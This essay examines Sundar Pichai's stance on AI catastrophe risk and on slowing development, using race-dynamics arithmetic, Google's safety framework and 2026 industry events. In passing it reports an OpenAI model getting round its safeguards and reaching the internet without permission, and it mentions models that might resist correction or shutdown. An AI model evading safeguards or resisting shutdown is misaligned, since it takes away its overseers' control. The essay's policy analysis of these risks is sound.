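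Pichai has a good reply to the cancellation result. The calculation compares leading with following, and D drops out because the race goes on either way. D does matter when racing is compared with a joint halt that everybody keeps to, because the halt avoids the disaster. The worse the disaster looks, the more attractive the halt becomes. The paper allows that a severe enough shock could push governments into making developers liable for damage or sharing out the winner's gains. So shared fear can help if it produces rules that change what each player gains by racing. Pichai seems to recognize this, as he has said that safety cannot come from one side alone and that governments would have to be involved in any pause.

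His climate comparison gives reasons for both hope and doubt. Nearly every country joined the Paris agreement of 2015, and cheaper solar power and new policies have since lowered the forecasts of warming. But each country sets its own target under the agreement and faces no penalty for missing it, and global emissions have risen in most years since. A partial response to climate change still helps, because two degrees of warming is better than three, but it's less clear that a partial response to a superintelligence that people cannot control would help.

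The ozone treaty is the more encouraging case. It worked partly because it restricted trade with countries that stayed out, rather than relying on goodwill, and a fund later helped poorer countries with the cost. DuPont, the largest producer of the harmful chemicals, was also developing substitutes it could sell. AI companies have nothing obvious to sell in place of their most capable models, and the same ability that makes a model valuable may make it dangerous.

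### Whether confidence weakens the effort

In the 2023 interview, Roose said that Pichai was telling people to be concerned while also saying that their concern made him less concerned. Pichai replied that "the way you get things wrong is by not worrying about it". He said he was concerned himself, and that it gave him hope to see so many important people worried, "and rightfully so".

The reply clears Pichai of inconsistency. A person can feel safer in a building because other people check the smoke alarms. But the reply does not fully answer the objection, because if everyone took comfort from everyone else's worry, fewer people would check. In the example above, if confidence in a rescue lowered the chance of one from 75 to 50 percent, the final risk would rise from 20 to about 27 percent.

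Hopelessness could also weaken the effort to avert a catastrophe, because people who think nothing can be done have little reason to try. This is probably the best defence of Pichai's tone. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, complained in November 2026 of a "particular form of lazy thinking" in the industry that treats superintelligence as inevitable. Pichai's confidence might motivate some people and make others complacent, and he has offered no evidence about which effect is larger.

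### The alarm of 2026

Events in September 2026 were a rough test of steps 2 and 3. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed him and put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported. A former Google DeepMind research engineer joined in a week later and urged a coordinated slowdown, according to The News International's *Former Google DeepMind researcher warns autonomous AI could wipe out humanity* (2026). By then Amodei had called for the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman had written that AI development "should be slower than it otherwise could be".

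This is evidence for Pichai's view. Two years earlier, few people would have expected rival chief executives to ask for a slower pace within days of each other. But the alarm was less closely tied to the danger than his argument requires. Coxon's resignation post set it off, about two months after the break-in at Hugging Face. Lichtenberg (2026) observed in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that others had said much the same before without the same effect. Forlini (2026) counted more than 150 million views of the post and objected that Coxon had not told anybody what to do.

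Opinion polls show slower and less steady change. The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reported from a Reuters/Ipsos survey that 73 percent of Americans were worried about the increased use of AI in June, up from 68 percent in 2023. That is a rise of five points during three years of very fast AI progress. Gallup found that Americans' attitudes towards AI improved for two years before worsening in 2026. Many of the worries are also about jobs and electricity bills, and might lead to retraining programmes and cheaper power without making a catastrophe less likely.

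Support for drastic measures seems to be broad. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill that would ban superintelligence and halt advanced AI development until a new federal body had set safety rules. According to Common Dreams, the left-leaning polling firm Data for Progress found 68 percent of likely voters in favour, including 63 percent of Republicans, and 25 percent against. The firm published the results a day after Coxon's post, so it had probably questioned most people before the alarm began. If so, the support predated the alarm, and Congress had not acted on it. The bill had not become law by early December.

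In the formula, the events of 2026 are a reason to raise the estimated chance of a response, perhaps by a fair amount. They are much weaker evidence about how much of the risk a response would remove, because there has been little response to measure apart from some steps by individual companies, such as Anthropic's delay to a training run. On 22 November, Wang warned that humanity could hardly keep control of unconstrained recursive self-improvement, and said that humanity's reaction over the next year would have great consequences. Giella reported that on the same day Elon Musk was boasting about SpaceX's plans for superintelligence.

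## Google's race to build AI and Pichai's answers on slowing down

Google was trying to catch up when Pichai first had to say whether it would slow down. Within weeks of ChatGPT's release, millions of people were asking it questions they might otherwise have typed into Google. Pichai announced Bard in February 2023. Bard got a fact about a space telescope wrong in an advertisement, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion of its market value in a day. Google still opened Bard to the public on 21 March. In *CEO Sundar Pichai uses Google’s PR offensive to highlight Bard’s flaws*, Fordyce and Murray (2023) wrote, "Google is worried. Very worried," and interpreted Pichai's openness about those flaws as an attempt to take the more principled course.

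The pause letter, published the same month, covered any system more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model. Pichai told Hard Fork that the spirit of the letter was good but that he could not see how anyone would carry out the pause. When Kevin Roose suggested that he could simply email his engineers, Pichai replied, "But if others aren't doing that, so what does that mean?" (Mollman, 2023, *Google CEO won’t commit to pausing A.I. development*). He saw "no way to do this effectively without getting governments involved".

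This is a better answer to Roose than to the letter. The signatories wanted all the laboratories to stop together, not Google alone, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if that could not happen quickly. Pichai agreed that governments might have to act, but he wanted regulation that people took their time over, and did not ask for a moratorium.

### The case against stopping alone

A company that stops building AI while its rivals continue loses customers, researchers and influence over how the technology develops, and it may not make anyone much safer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Google has a one-in-three chance of building the first truly dangerous system, and that the system would cause a disaster 20 percent of the time if Google built it and 30 percent of the time if a rival did. The overall risk is then about 27 percent. If Google drops out, a rival is certain to get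 there first, and the risk rises to 30 percent.

The result holds only if Google is the more careful developer. If its system would cause a disaster 40 percent of the time, dropping out would lower the overall risk from about 33 percent to 30. Most developers presumably believe they are more careful than the others, so some of them must be wrong.

The calculation also leaves out how long a halt would delay the first dangerous system. A leading company that stops can delay it by roughly its lead over the next company, while a company in third place may not delay it. But a halt could also ease the pressure on rivals or persuade governments that the danger is real. Few companies could train such models in 2023, so a halt by Google would have been hard to ignore.

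Google also sells computing power to its competitors, which gives it influence that most of them lack. In the May 2026 interview *Sundar Pichai on A.I. Backlash, the Future of Work*, Roose and his co-host asked Pichai why Google did not keep its AI chips for itself. He answered that selling them brought economies of scale, and that Anthropic researchers' use of the chips helped Google design better ones. Google could in principle attach safety conditions to those sales, though competition authorities might object, and customers could buy from Nvidia instead.

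### What Google did from 2023 to 2025

Google sped up during the six months in which the letter had asked labs not to train models more powerful than GPT-4. On 20 April 2023 Pichai announced the merger that formed Google DeepMind and said it would accelerate the company's progress. In May he told Google's developer conference that a new model, Gemini, was already in training. Google released Gemini that December and said its largest version beat GPT-4 on most of the standard tests.

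On 4 February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons, along with one on surveillance, from the AI principles Pichai had published in 2018. In a blog post explaining the new principles, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis pointed to global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. The weapons pledge had little to do with how fast Google built AI, but it was a restraint that Google had accepted without waiting for its rivals, and it lasted less than seven years. Its end can be read as support for Pichai's view that such restraints do not hold, or as Google making that view come true. The subject still drew protest in June 2026, when students walked out of his Stanford commencement address over Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with the Israeli government (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google’s Sundar Pichai chose optimism over AI at Stanford*).

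Six days after the pledge disappeared, Pichai told a summit of governments and AI companies in Paris that the biggest risk could be "missing out". He had written much the same in 2020. That claim is hard to reconcile with the "pretty high" risk of catastrophe he discussed with Fridman four months later, unless he meant the biggest risk for a country deciding whether to invest, which is quite possible given his audience.

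Google has also set rules for itself in its Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024. The framework defines "critical capability levels", meaning abilities that could let a model cause severe harm without precautions. They cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and the ability to greatly speed up AI research, among other things. When Google's tests show signs that a model is approaching a level, the company has to decide on tighter security and limits on use. In September 2025 it added manipulation to the list and said more about models that might resist attempts to correct them or shut them down.

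The framework has a loophole that resembles Pichai's answer to Roose. In the February 2025 version, Google wrote that its adoption of these protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. The Future of Life Institute's safety index of December 2025 gave Google DeepMind a C overall, while Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of very capable systems. The institute organised the pause letter, so it is not neutral, but it graded Google's competitors by the same criteria.

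### Spending and speeches in 2026

In February 2026 Alphabet planned capital spending of $175 billion to $185 billion for the year, mostly on data centres and their chips. Pichai defended the plan at a briefing in New Delhi, saying the build-out was moving "10 times faster" than earlier industrial revolutions, according to Fortune. By July Alphabet had raised the plan to between $195 billion and $205 billion, and its free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, had turned negative for the first time in decades. Those figures come from a headline on the Chinese business site 每经网's *谷歌CEO：公司正牺牲云业务短期收入支持前沿AI研发，2027年算力难以锁定* (2026). Much of the money serves cloud customers and Google's ordinary products, so Google spends less than the total on racing towards AGI.

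The day after that briefing, he addressed world leaders at the opening of the AI Impact Summit. In his prepared text, *No technology has me dreaming bigger than AI* (Pichai, 2026), he asked them to pursue AI boldly, approach it responsibly and work on it together. On responsibility, he discussed unequal access, changing jobs and tools for spotting AI-made content. He said governments had a role as regulators, "setting important rules of the road and addressing key risks", but did not say which risks. He mentioned neither catastrophe nor slowing down. An opening ceremony is a poor occasion for either, but he did tell the audience that the world was on the cusp of "hyperprogress".

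In April he said, "Once again, America must take the lead and develop it boldly and responsibly," in remarks that Business Today's *Sundar Pichai’s AI warning* (2026) attributes to an interview with *60 Minutes*. A profile published alongside the Hard Fork transcript describes him as less worried about Americans adopting open Chinese models than about whether the United States is working hard enough to keep its lead. In 2020 he had said at Davos that no one country or set of countries could make AI safe. He could believe both, since a country might want to be ahead when it negotiates. But other governments are less likely to accept a joint limit from a country whose companies insist on leading, and Pichai has not explained how he would get from American leadership to such a limit.

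He was also answering doubts about whether Google was leading. On Hard Fork in May, he admitted that it was "a bit behind" in agentic coding, where an AI system works on a large program for hours with little help. *Pichai Says Google Needs Gemini 4 To Compete At The Frontier* (Southern, 2026) reported that he told investors in July that Google needed the model to compete at the next frontier. *Google is not losing the AI race, Pichai tells doubters* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he conceded the weakness in coding but denied that Google was losing. When the model came out that autumn, *Google's journey back to the AI frontier* (Oreskovic, 2026) treated it as a return to the frontier. A company that is behind has the least to offer by halting alone, because that wouldn't slow the frontier, and it has the most to gain if everyone else stops.

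The Hard Fork hosts asked Pichai whether the American government should examine new models before their release, which seemed likely to be part of an expected executive order. He called the approach "prudent", and gave the example of a model that finds a security flaw affecting a government agency. He did not want the process to "overly slow things down", but added that the balance might shift as the technology advanced. This is about as close as he has come to saying he would accept a slower pace, and he did not say what would shift the balance.

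### Recursive self-improvement

Engineers at an AI laboratory write code, run experiments and use the results to build a better model. Recursive self-improvement begins when AI systems do enough of this work that each generation noticeably speeds up the development of the next. In the extreme case, people are no longer involved, and there may be hardly any time to check a model before it has built its successor.

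Pichai described this in May as a continuum. He said Google's coding tool Antigravity could already build a simple operating system in about 12 hours, a job that would take a person thousands of hours. Use of such tools inside Google was doubling every week. In the same interview, he said that the field had not got there yet and that laboratories had to "avoid race conditions". He most likely meant a race between companies, although programmers use the phrase for a fault in which the outcome depends on which process finishes first.

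He returned to the subject in October on the Big Technology Podcast, in his first long interview after the release of Gemini 4 Argon, Google's strongest model. Sergey Brin had told colleagues that Google relied more heavily on models to help develop Argon. *谷歌CEO最新访谈* ("Latest interview with Google's CEO"; 龙, 2026) reports that Pichai said the field was still a long way from the end state and that AI agents were working alongside human researchers. According to 每经网, he also said that Google's programmers had submitted 30 percent more code in the four weeks after Argon's release and had withdrawn about a third fewer of their changes. These are Google's own figures, and an increase in code does not necessarily mean that research is moving faster.

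In the same interview he gave this feedback loop as a reason for staying at the frontier. As 龙 summarises the argument, if today's models help to build tomorrow's, a company with a mediocre model will have a mediocre successor too. The argument is probably sound, but it weakens what he said in May. It implies that falling behind harms a company more as AI does more of the research, so the incentive to race is strongest at the stage when he wants companies not to. Goodwill seems unlikely to be enough at that point. They would need an enforceable agreement, which he has not proposed.

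Pichai also put speed ahead of short-term revenue when allocating computing power. In May he said that selling chips to others did not constrain Google's own research, as long as Google could make enough of them. By October it could not make enough. *Almost 25 Trillion Tokens in 72 Hours* (Dominguez, 2026) quotes him as saying that having enough computing power to invest in the frontier was "non-negotiable", and he acknowledged that Google's cloud business was giving up short-term revenue as a result.

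Google did briefly delay the general release of Argon. A select group of cyber defenders got the model on 30 September, and developers and businesses got it on 13 October, according to EconoTimes' *Pichai Expects Gemini 5.0 to Improve on Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). "We took our time with it," Pichai said on the podcast. The delay was useful because it gave defenders about two weeks to find and repair weaknesses before attackers could use the model. But it did not slow work on the next model, Gemini 5.0, which Pichai already expected to be a substantial advance.

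### What his colleagues have said

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for laboratories to pace the development of their strongest models. Elon Musk and Sam Altman agreed within hours. Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind and is Alphabet's chief scientist, wrote that evening that the details needed working through but "the direction is correct". In *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Berkowitz (2026) counted this as an endorsement by all four of the biggest laboratories. Pichai does not appear in the article, and he does not seem to have publicly endorsed the essay since.

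Other senior people at Google have also been more direct than Pichai. Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, put the odds of human extinction from AI at "not zero" in August and said anything more precise would be a guess (Royle (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*). Kanchwala (2026), in *We Think This Technology Is Too Important Not to Regulate*, reported in October that Manyika said "capability development should not outrun our ability to manage risks and complexities". A company that followed this principle strictly would have to slow down whenever its safety work fell behind. Pichai may well agree with all three, and nothing suggests he tried to stop them from speaking, but he has not publicly adopted their views.

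In the October interview, Pichai proposed common standards, which he compared to accounting rules and independent auditors. He wanted outside bodies to be able to evaluate AI systems. He also described safety at Google as a series of layers, including alignment research, live monitoring and isolated test environments. Amodei's plan also included outside evaluators, so the two men are not far apart on oversight. But in 龙's account, Pichai did not call for a slower pace.

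### Anthropic's delay as a test

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model until at least January to address safety and security concerns, though no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic would also try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to help improve later ones, which he presented as a first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of them got round its safeguards and reached the internet without permission. Both companies acknowledged that slowing down would hurt their competitive position, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

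The time gained from such a delay depends on how far behind the next company is. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Anthropic is in front and waits six weeks while a rival three days behind carries on. The first dangerous system then arrives only three days later than it would have. If the gap is that small, the delay supports what Pichai told Roose in 2023. If the nearest rival is two months behind, the system arrives the full six weeks later. Amodei accepts a version of this argument for countries. He wrote in September that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states, chiefly China.

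But the delay may also make Anthropic's next model harder to steal or easier to control, and a count of days doesn't measure that benefit. In the earlier calculation, such an improvement would lower the chance that Anthropic's system causes a disaster while leaving its chance of coming first about the same. The delay also shows that a company can stop for a while without being ruined and without waiting for governments. Pichai may well have been right that one company cannot do much about the speed of the whole field, but that doesn't make a pause by one company useless, and Google could copy this one.

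### Conviction or convenience

Pichai's record is consistent with a belief that only governments can solve the problem. He has asked for regulation since 2020, told Roose in 2023 that a pause would need governments, and described governments as regulators in New Delhi. If he thinks Google would achieve nothing by stopping alone, he has no reason to stop before the rules arrive, and spending $205 billion is not hypocritical. The spending is also little evidence of whether he is sincere, because a chief executive who cared only about winning would have built Gemini 4 too.

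A less charitable view is that Google gives up nothing by giving the warning. Pichai gets credit for candour, governments take the responsibility, and the company carries on as before. His requests to governments are better evidence on this than what Google has built, and he has asked for rather little. In the statements described here, he has asked for proportionate, balanced rules that don't come too slowly, and more recently for independent evaluators. He has not proposed a limit on training, a licence that a regulator could refuse, or the conditions under which a government should order a halt. Someone who thought the risk was high, and that only governments could lower it, would surely have proposed at least one of these.

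He may have kept quiet about such details for a decent reason. When Amodei and Altman called for a slower pace, David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared them to slow down voluntarily and suggested they wanted "regulatory capture", meaning rules written to suit themselves. Google is larger than Anthropic or OpenAI and would face the same charge, which would be more justified in its case.

That does not explain why Pichai has never offered to stop if the others do. He could say publicly that Google would halt its largest training runs once named competitors had verifiably halted theirs. Google would give up nothing unless they accepted, and the offer would fully answer his 2023 objection that others were not stopping. Hassabis came fairly close to making this offer in September. Until Pichai does so himself, it is reasonable to believe that he means what he says about governments but to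 doubt that he is trying very hard to get them to act.
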